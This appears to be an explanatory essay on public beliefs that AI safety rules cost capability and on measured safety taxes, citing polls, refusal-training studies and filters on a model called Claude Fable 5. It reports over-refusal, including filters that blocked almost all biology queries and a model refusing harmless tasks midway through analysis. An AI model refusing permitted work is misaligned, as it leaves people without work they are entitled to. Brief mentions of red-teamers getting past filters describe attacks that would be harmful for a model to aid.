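# Public beliefs that AI safety rules reduce capability, and their effect on support for regulation

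## The belief that safety costs capability, and how it could change support for rules

Several governments have passed or proposed laws that require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to guard against harm. Opponents often argue that such rules will make AI less capable or let another country take the lead in AI. How this argument affects public support for the rules depends on whether people believe it, and whether believing it makes them less willing to support the rules. It may not, because a person who thinks the rules hold AI back can support them anyway, or support them for that reason.

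Capability means what an AI system can do, and how well. A system that writes a working program nine times out of ten is more capable at programming than one that does so five times out of ten. A safety requirement is a legal duty on AI developers whose purpose is to reduce harm. It might require a company to test a system before release, build in safeguards (such as a refusal to help with making weapons) or keep development within some limit. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, and the alignment tax is the performance, time or money that developers give up to do it.

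The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. The performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores on a task than the unaligned one. It can also be measured as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's score, so a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. This tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores. The development tax covers researchers' effort, computing costs and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready. Contributors to the forum LessWrong, in their entry *Alignment tax*, use "Max Tax" for the extreme case in which aligning a system would destroy all of its performance. They expect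 the actual tax to fall somewhere between zero and that extreme.

An alignment tax can be an argument for regulation. Leike's point about markets implies that companies in hard competition can't accept a large tax unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them. A law can do that within one country but not for competitors abroad, so the same tax can also be an argument against a national law.

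### Three versions of the belief

The trade-off belief is that making AI safer makes it less capable, slower to develop or less competitive. People may think that a safer product is less useful, that rules slow development, or that rules make their country lose its lead, and they can hold any one of these beliefs while rejecting the other two. The third is the competitiveness belief, and in American debate the country that takes the lead is nearly always China.

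Leike writes that when OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, its cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and that the rival image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards at launch, were more widely adopted. He adds that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. An illustrator who kept running into refusals has a decent reason to think that the safer product is less useful. She has no reason yet to think that progress has slowed, since a filter on a finished model need not delay the next one. She also hasn't learned anything about China, where companies may well be adding filters of their own.

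Someone who favours six months of testing before any release accepts that the rule slows development, but may expect the product to be just as useful when it arrives. They may also expect their country to keep its lead, either because foreign developers are more than six months behind or because those developers will face similar delays. The difference between slowing down and losing the lead matters in current politics. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because he fears that China will gain. His objection adds the assumption that China would not slow down too.

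People can also hold the competitiveness belief without the others. For example, a critic of a law requiring developers to publish their testing methods in detail might accept that the models will be as good as before and come out on schedule, but still object that foreign engineers will read the documents and catch up faster.

Public arguments tend to combine the versions of this belief. The Washington Examiner, in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported a warning from some in the industry that rules could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. A listener may accept that rules would slow development but doubt that this would put the country at a disadvantage, so a poll that asks about only one of these claims does not measure belief in the other.

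### How large the cost is, and how much it matters

Each version of this belief is a factual claim, or at least a forecast, about how much capability, time or advantage would be lost if a rule passed. How much a person minds that loss is a preference. Two people can agree that a testing law would delay new models by a year but disagree about whether a year matters.

Most polls on the subject measure whether people prefer safety rules to faster AI development, but not whether they believe the rules reduce capability. Pollsters commonly present the tradeoff as given and ask respondents what they would choose. In Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, for example, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI in place "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data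 Security*). Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development, even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

Gallup asked respondents to suppose that safety rules would slow AI down, so the 80% of Americans who favored the rules do not necessarily believe that rules have this effect. The question cannot separate people who expect no slowdown from people who expect a large one and accept it, because both would be in the 80%.

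Even as a measure of preference, the question is a little imprecise. "More slowly" might mean a delay of a week or a decade, and each respondent has to assume a length. Some will presumably base that assumption on what they already believe, and others may not take the premise seriously at all. Beliefs can therefore affect the answers, but no one can infer the beliefs from the answers.

Some polls ask whether people would support stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority chose stricter rules even when told that this could mean ceding the lead. Voters also appear to value the lead, since most respondents to an earlier survey by the same firm supported keeping it. Similarly,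 80% of the Gallup respondents favored rules, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was an acceptable way to reduce that risk.

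### A simple model of support

A small piece of arithmetic keeps these quantities apart. Suppose that a person's support for a safety requirement is the good they expect from it minus the bad:

support = v × perceived risk reduction − w × perceived capability loss

Here v is how much the person values reducing risk, and w is how much they mind losing capability. Both are preferences, whereas the two "perceived" terms are beliefs. "Capability loss" can mean a weaker product, a delay or a lost lead. The person favours the rule if the total is positive. The units are arbitrary, so only the total's sign and the direction in which it moves are meaningful. In the slides for *Understanding Tax Policy*, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva (2020) similarly writes a person's preferred tax policy as a function of perceived effects on the economy, perceived effects on who gains and loses, and considerations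 of fairness.

Take a person with v = 1 who expects the rule to reduce risk by 0.3, and let w and the expected loss vary.

| Person | w | Perceived capability loss | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds losing capability, expects a small loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Minds losing capability, expects a large loss | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Wants AI slowed, expects a small loss | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.1 | +0.4 |
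| Wants AI slowed, expects a large loss | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.35 | +0.65 |

For someone who minds the loss, raising the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.7 turns a supporter into a mild opponent. Support reaches zero at 0.6, where the two terms cancel. Opponents of regulation count on this effect when they argue that safety rules reduce capability. For someone who wants AI slowed, w is negative, so the loss counts as a benefit and the same change in belief raises support from +0.4 to +0.65. Such people are common. 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

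Average support can therefore hide the effect of this belief. Suppose that half of a sample has w = 0.5 and the other half has w = −0.5, and that a researcher persuades everyone to expect a loss of 0.7 instead of 0.2. Support falls by 0.25 in one half and rises by 0.25 in the other, so the average stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that the belief has no effect on support, even though everyone's support changed. If support fell by 0.25 in 60% of the sample and rose by 0.25 in the other 40%, the average would fall by just 0.05.

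Support alone is also weak evidence of belief. A person with w = 0.5 who expects a loss of 0.2 has support of +0.2, and so does a person with w = 0.1 who expects a loss of 1.0. The second person expects five times the loss but minds each unit of it a fifth as much. A person with w = 0.5 who expects safety work to improve the product, with an expected loss of −0.2, has support of +0.4. That matches the support of the person who wants AI slowed and expects a small loss, though the two disagree about whether safety work reduces capability and whether a reduction would be bad.

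The model is crude in at least two ways. First, it uses a single w, though people may feel differently about different kinds of capability loss. Someone can welcome a slower pace (w = −0.5 for delay) and dread a Chinese lead (w = 0.5 for lost advantage). If he expects 0.2 of each, the two terms cancel and his support stays at 0.3, even though he cares about both. A speech that persuaded him only that rules would help China take the lead would lower his support, while one that persuaded him only that they would slow AI would raise it. Second, the model assumes that support changes linearly with the expected loss, which is probably wrong. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. For someone with that view, w is negative for a modest slowdown and becomes positive at some point before a complete stop.

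### Which way the influence runs

A poll might find that people who expect safety rules to greatly reduce AI capability also tend to oppose those rules. The belief may have lowered their support, their opposition may have led them to expect a larger loss, or they may have taken both views from a party they trust. The correlation would look the same in all three cases, but the argument that rules harm capability would have much persuasive force only in the first.

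A survey taken at one time cannot show which of these paths is correct. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults from 2023 and found that perceived risk strongly predicted support for restricting AI. After adjustment for trust and demographics, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in perceived risk was associated with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for banning advanced systems. Fear may well produce the support, but people who already dislike AI may also rate its risks higher. The survey also cannot show how the belief that rules reduce capability affects support, because slowing AI was itself the policy respondents were asked about, and anyone with a negative w would have agreed with it.

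To show that a belief changes support, a researcher has to change the belief and nothing else. The French economists Douenne and Fabre came close in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). They surveyed French adults about a carbon tax that would return its revenue to households. In one part of the study, the payment went only to people below an income line that varied at random, so two people with the same income could differ by chance in whether they qualified. Comparing such people, Douenne and Fabre estimated that becoming convinced they would personally gain raised people's chance of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points.

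But beliefs about cost do not always affect support that much. In the final version of Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy*, Americans who thought that higher taxes hurt the economy supported them less, but views about fairness and government mattered more. Showing randomly chosen respondents a video about the economic costs of taxation did not change their support, while a video that explained both the costs and the effects on inequality raised it. These results are what we would expect if w is small compared with v, and a belief about AI rules could be just as widespread and have just as little effect on support. Neither the carbon tax result nor the income tax result transfers directly to AI rules, because those taxes affect a household's own budget in a way that AI rules mostly do not.

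An experiment of this kind can mislead if it changes more than the researcher intended. Some people who are told that a law will slow AI a good deal will infer that it must be a strict law that prevents more harm. In the earlier example, a person with w = 0.5 expects a risk reduction of 0.3 and a loss of 0.2. If the message raises the loss to 0.4 and unintentionally raises the risk reduction to 0.4, support stays at +0.2, and the experiment misses a real effect of the cost belief. Political scientists call the remedy information equivalence, which means that the versions of a question should differ in only one respect, both in their wording and in what respondents infer from them.

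In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. The 14,239 respondents in seven countries first read balanced accounts of AI's benefits and risks. They then chose between pairs of proposed regulations, each meant to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Respondents favoured safety by 12 percentage points, and the lead was larger among those who saw AI as risky. Because the features were randomised, this is good evidence about what people want a regulation to aim at. But respondents never estimated how much a safety rule would reduce innovation, so the experiment doesn't show how large they believe the trade-off is.

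There is also evidence that people's support for a policy shapes their beliefs. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people who dislike the remedy for a problem come to doubt the problem. In one of their experiments, 22% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market (*How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate*, 2014). Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. In the model, this effect changes how much danger people see, and so how much risk they think a rule could reduce. The experiment does not show that people who dislike regulation also exaggerate its downsides, but Douenne and Fabre found something close to that. Opponents of the carbon tax tended to dismiss good news about it and accept bad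 news. Douenne and Fabre conclude that causation ran both ways between belief and support.

The effect of party cues is harder to isolate because parties supply opinions and supposed facts together. Researchers can study moments when a party changes how it describes the facts. In *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018) studied Denmark, where the centre-right government abruptly began to describe the public deficit as more serious. They had interviewed the same people in five waves around the change. The government's supporters came to see the deficit as more serious, while its opponents rejected that view. Two randomised experiments gave similar results. Repeated interviews can show which opinion changed first, as long as nothing else important happened between them.

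Party cues should influence voters most on policies they know little about. A summary of research from the LSE (2019) reports that parties strongly influence opinion on unfamiliar policies, but have less influence once voters can work out the consequences. AI rules are unfamiliar to most people, but until recently the parties offered few cues about them. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 US state legislators and traced several state laws from 2019 to 2022. They found that partisan cues were unsettled and the two parties often cooperated, but that the room for cooperation later narrowed. In early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans still said that the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

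Republicans and Democrats had about equally favourable views of AI firms in 2024, but two years later Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had worsened, according to poll results in The Washington Times (2026). The change followed the arrival of an administration that favours deregulation and talks of national competitiveness, as expected under the party-cue path. A simpler explanation, that Democrats reacted to the companies' own conduct, would also fit. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after they heard their party's case, and ask separately how much the rules would reduce capability and how much that would matter to them.

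## What safety measures cost AI systems in practice

To judge whether people overestimate how much safety rules reduce AI capability, we need to know the actual reduction. Developers and outside testers have measured parts of it, mainly as lower test scores and refused requests, and its size varies greatly between measures. It also depends on what the model is compared with. A model with strict filters does worse than the same model without them, but its users may still be better off than if the developer had not released it.

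### Training a model to do what people want

The term "alignment tax" is a few years older than the measurements. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add, so an early form of the worry was about delay. Christiano instead wanted a name for the competence he would give up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants.

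Amanda Askell and colleagues adopted the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and described alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. They found that simple alignment methods lowered the coding scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a similar finding, in which only models below about 10 billion parameters had an alignment tax. If that pattern is general, the tax mostly affects small models, and leading commercial models are far larger.

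The best-known early test was OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for it to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings. GPT-3 then answered new requests, the second model scored its answers, and training pushed GPT-3 towards higher scores. The researchers called the result InstructGPT.

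Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

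The same training lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back in reduced these declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. The final training of the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The contractors' pay was an additional cost.

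InstructGPT's training made the model more capable for the people who used it. But it's an awkward example for an argument about safety rules, because the model learned mainly to follow instructions rather than to refuse dangerous ones. Ouyang and colleagues report that it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

### Training a model to refuse

The larger losses appear when developers teach a finished model to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and trained each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The DirectRefusal examples had a short stock thought before the refusal, while the SafeChain examples had long reasoning. The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

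Before safety training, the main model, s1.1-32B, had an average accuracy of 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science. Training with DirectRefusal reduced accuracy to 32.5% and harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. Training with SafeChain reduced accuracy to 56.3% and harmful answers to 30.8%. The table gives results for all three models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | GPQA accuracy: before → DirectRefusal / SafeChain | Harmful answers: before → DirectRefusal / SafeChain |
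|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% → 35.4% / 51.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% → 40.4% / 54.5% | 50.7% → 6.3% / 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% → 34.8% / 41.4% | 29.5% → 1.2% / 30.5% |

All three started as the same model, which scored 40.4% on GPQA before it was trained to reason. DirectRefusal therefore erased the whole gain from reasoning training, and left two of the three scoring below the original model. Safety training can also lower accuracy without making a model safer, as happened when LIMO32B lost eight points with SafeChain (last row).

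*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the quantity a formal definition. Let θ₀ stand for the model before safety training, θ for the model after it, and J for its score on reasoning tests. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a safety tax whenever Δ is negative. For s1.1-32B, Δ is 32.5 − 63.4 = −30.9 points with DirectRefusal and −7.1 points with SafeChain. The definition leaves out money, delay and harmless questions that the model now refuses.

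*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an effect that training on safety data will "inevitably" have. That is hard to reconcile with the results above, in which replacing one set of 1,000 examples with another cut the capability loss by three quarters, though it also left the model much less safe. The procedure Huang and colleagues tested was also simplified, taking about ten minutes on eight processors. Although it is a reasonable way to show that the problem exists, it is a poor guide to how much capability a company would lose if it spent months trying to avoid the problem.

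Work from 2026 suggests that the training method causes much of the loss in reasoning ability. When a model trains on refusals written by another model or a person, it has to learn an unfamiliar style of reasoning as well as when to refuse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by first rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with standard training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on another set of examples, while maintaining safety. The more the examples differed from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a second cause. Standard training adjusts the model on every word of an example, although only a few words decide whether it refuses,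 so the proposed method concentrates the adjustment on those words.

Those gains are relative to standard training and do not show that the loss of capability has gone to zero, though there is some reason to think it could get close. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares four open models with copies whose mechanism for refusing has been removed. Removing it leaves most of a model's other abilities intact, which suggests that adding it need not damage them much. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings hold for particular models and do not show that safety as a whole is separable in this way. It concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

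Refusal training can also make a model turn down harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Training now seems to cause little of this. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 model still responded safely to harmful requests at high rates, while its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. The refusals that annoy Claude's users now come largely from a separate layer of software.

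### Filters: the case of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic gave selected organisations the same underlying model, named Claude Mythos 5, with some of these filters lifted. The filters limited what most customers could get the model to do without reducing its underlying capability.

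Anthropic said that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of a separate set of workplace tasks. It still ranked Fable 5 first on the main index.

Another tester, Vals AI, scored the models in two ways, first accepting the weaker model's answers and then counting every task that needed them as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the results for Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the results for Fable 5's successor, released in September.

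| Model | Test | Weaker model's answers accepted | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (a broad range of work tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The filters lowered Fable 5's score by at most about a fifth of a percentage point on the broad index and by up to 38 points on graduate science. The science figure overstates the loss for anyone who has the weaker Opus 4.8 as a backup, since that model evidently answered most of the blocked questions correctly. Outside testers could not find out how much better the unfiltered model, Mythos 5, would have done on the same questions because it was not public. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer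 tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The gap hints that switching models lowers performance, but the diverted tasks may simply have been harder.

The loss fell heavily on a few professions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August the company narrowed the filter, which cut the rerouting of biology-related requests by about 85% in its own testing, but it said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 still refused harmless tasks, often after it had begun the analysis, which wasted the work already done. Customers also pay for rerouted requests.

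Anthropic's documentation, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, describes hidden measures that made Fable 5 less effective at some AI research and were expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. According to Anthropic's explanation, also on Willison's blog, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to get right, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false alarms. Being open about a safeguard can therefore cause more harmless requests to be refused. The episode also shows that a measure affecting very little traffic can provoke a large reaction, at least when customers believe that a company has secretly weakened its product.

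Anthropic reports that Fable 5, with its filters, complied with none of the harmful requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner sent it, some of which used 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. Outsiders working for a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method that unlocked everything, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. These results all come from the company's own reports. Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class to a small group of organisations and said that it would release such models widely only with strong safeguards. If that is so, the filters also gave the public a more capable model than it would otherwise have had, and the proper comparison for most customers is between the filtered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

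### Testing before release

Testing delays a model's release but doesn't make the model less capable. The length of the delay depends on how long the tests take and what happens when a model fails. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike points out that developers already carry out alignment training in successive steps, beginning with collecting prompts and examples, so part of the delay exists even without a legal requirement.

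Anthropic estimated in August that holding Fable 5 back until it had a more precise biology filter would have postponed general access by weeks or months. It instead released the model on time with a crude filter, accepting refused requests in place of a delay. A legal duty could force the opposite choice. A law that penalised false alarms would favour waiting, while a law that set only a deadline for safeguards would favour broad filters.

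According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on July 1, with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

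It is unclear whether taking the model off the market for 19 days improved safety much. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though researchers at the US Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. An export order is also less precise than a testing law, which would normally apply before customers depended on a product. The 19 days are evidence that a government's safety decision can take a leading model off the market for weeks, but I would not use them to estimate the burden of a testing law.

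### Reporting duties and limits on development

A duty to report test results or accidents does not change the model either. Writing the reports takes staff time, and the developer may also lose out if they reveal something useful to competitors. Keeping the records can have side effects too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began storing all customer traffic with the model for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, then declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions. As a result, outsiders knew less about the model.

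Unlike other safety measures, limits on development are meant to reduce or delay capability. A cap on the computation used to train a model has no effect if no developer wants to exceed it, but a large effect if every developer does. Even then, capability need not fall in proportion. Ouyang and colleagues improved helpfulness more by training with human feedback than by making the model a hundred times larger, so a developer working under a cap could focus on improvements that need less computation. It is unknown how much this would improve current models, and a cap that also covered later training would rule it out.

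### Which versions of the belief are right

The belief that a safer AI product is less capable is false for the kind of training that made InstructGPT but true for crude refusal training, which halved one model's reasoning accuracy. The effect of filters depends on what the product is used for. An accountant using Fable 5 would hardly have noticed a loss, while a biologist might reasonably have thought the product was useless for her work. Test scores don't measure how such experiences affect people's view of the whole product, which is a question for psychology.

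Safety measures can delay a single release by weeks or perhaps months, which gives some support to the belief that safety slows development. The delay affects when customers get access, but doesn't necessarily slow work on the next model. None of these figures covers the full cost of complying with a law, which would also include lawyers, documentation and audits, and could be a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic.

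Test scores are least useful for judging the belief that safety rules hand the lead to other countries. One of Fable 5's filters is meant to stop what Anthropic describes as large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. If the filter succeeds, it slows the United States' competitors rather than helping them, though it occasionally inconveniences American customers.

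## Experiments on products and hazards: when people expect safety to cost performance

Most people will never compare the test scores of filtered and unfiltered AI models, so when they hear that a model is safe, they have to guess whether it is also less capable. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied guesses like this for decades, on subjects from nuclear power to drain cleaner. They have found that people sometimes make a halo inference, assuming that something good in one respect is good in others too, so a safer model is probably better overall. People also make compensatory inferences, in which a strength in one respect must mean a weakness in another, so whatever made the model safer probably made it less capable.

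### Judging benefit from risk

The evidence for halo inferences comes mostly from research on hazards. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, found that people who judge a technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. These judgments followed people's overall opinion, so those who liked an activity saw little risk and much benefit in it. If anything, actual risks and benefits should rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

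Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their general good or bad feeling about it, instead of working out each one separately. They called this mental shortcut the affect heuristic. But people could produce the same pattern without relying on that feeling, if they subtracted a technology's dangers from its advantages and reported the balance whichever question the researcher asked.

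To separate feeling from calculation, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, they calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students, where −1 would mean that benefit ratings fell in perfect step as risk ratings rose and 0 would mean no relation. The average was −0.37 for hurried students and −0.12 for the others. With groups this small, the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. Students who had time to think still tended to rate riskier items as less beneficial. When the researchers compared each student's own ratings across items, leaving out the two most extreme ones, the average correlation was −0.33 for unhurried students and −0.45 for hurried ones, and it was negative for 22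 of the 26 unhurried students. Time to think may therefore weaken the link between risk and benefit ratings, but it doesn't remove it. People who answer a pollster's questions about AI while busy with something else are probably more like the hurried students.

The second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risk or benefit would change their view of the other. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, so readers who judged the two separately had no reason to change the other rating. After students read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the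 text had not mentioned benefits.

That text also partly credits the industry's safety record to heavy federal regulation, with government inspectors at every plant. Readers who learned that regulation had helped keep nuclear power safe therefore came to see nuclear power as more beneficial. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a safety requirement, but the rules it described were old, and nobody asked the students whether inspectors made the plants less productive.

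Individual responses varied more than the averages suggest. The 219 students each read three texts, and the text moved its target rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 readings. In those cases, the other rating moved as expected under a halo inference 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. A student in the last group might have accepted that natural gas was safer than she had thought and then lowered her rating of its benefits, which would fit a compensatory inference. Halo responses outnumbered compensatory ones by only about two to one, even in the experiment that made the affect heuristic famous. Some of these movements are surely noise, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

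The result has replicated fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and a preregistered analysis plan. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the attribute that their text did not discuss.

| Message of the text | Rating it did not discuss | Average change | Change a halo predicts |
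|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 | Down |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 | Up |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 | Down |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 | Up |

The effect in the last row did not replicate. People who learned that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings but did not come to see it as riskier. In the original experiment, two of the three low-benefit texts also failed to produce the predicted change. The rows about risk matter most for AI rules, and the effect in those rows is robust.

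Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may read "risky" as a word for bad and "beneficial" as a word for good, in which case any bad news would lower any rating of merit. This matters for AI because "capable" is not a word for good in the same way. Someone frightened of AI could easily think that a restrained model would benefit society more but be able to do less. The hazard experiments measured only perceived benefit, so they don't show whether a halo effect would extend to capability.

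### Why an ethical detergent seems weaker

Compensatory inferences can be based on the idea that manufacturers have limited budgets. If two detergents cost the same and one is less harmful to rivers, a shopper may conclude that the other cleans better. The marketing researcher Alexander Chernev has studied a related habit, in which people rate a product that advertises one strong feature higher on that feature than an all-in-one product that makes the same claim. Raghunathan, Naylor and Hoyer described a more specific belief in 2006, that unhealthy food tastes better. People could learn this from meals in childhood, without reasoning about manufacturers' budgets.

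In *The Sustainability Liability*, Luchs, Naylor and colleagues (2010) suspected that people associate ethical products with gentleness and unethical ones with strength. They called a product ethical or sustainable if it had good effects on society or the environment. They began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The 39 students in the final sample took an average of 1.05 seconds per item when one key stood for ethical companies and gentle products and the other for selfish companies and strong products. They took 1.47 seconds when the pairs were swapped. The swapped pairs came first, so practice may explain part of the gap.

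In the word lists, the researchers put "safe product" among the gentle phrases, and "effective product" and "gets the job done" among the strong ones. If the public shares that grouping, a safety requirement suggests to people that a product will be gentle. But the test can't show that people think safe products are less effective, because the researchers had put safety and effectiveness in opposite lists beforehand.

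Luchs and colleagues then showed 143 students two brands of baby shampoo and two of car shampoo. The brands in each pair were identical except that one had an ethics rating of 10 and the other a rating of 5. Students rated preference from 1 to 9, where 9 meant definitely the more ethical brand. Those who answered for themselves favoured the ethical brand about equally for baby shampoo (7.73) and car shampoo (7.49). Those who answered for the average American gave it 7.20 for baby shampoo but 6.13 for car shampoo, so wanting a strong product weakened the preference for the ethical brand without reversing it. In a later experiment with laundry detergent, the preference did reverse, but again only when students answered for the average person.

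Luchs and colleagues take the answers about other people as the honest ones, since few people like to admit that they would pass over an ethical product. But the students may also have had a low opinion of the average American, in which case their own stated preferences would be a better guide to what they believed.

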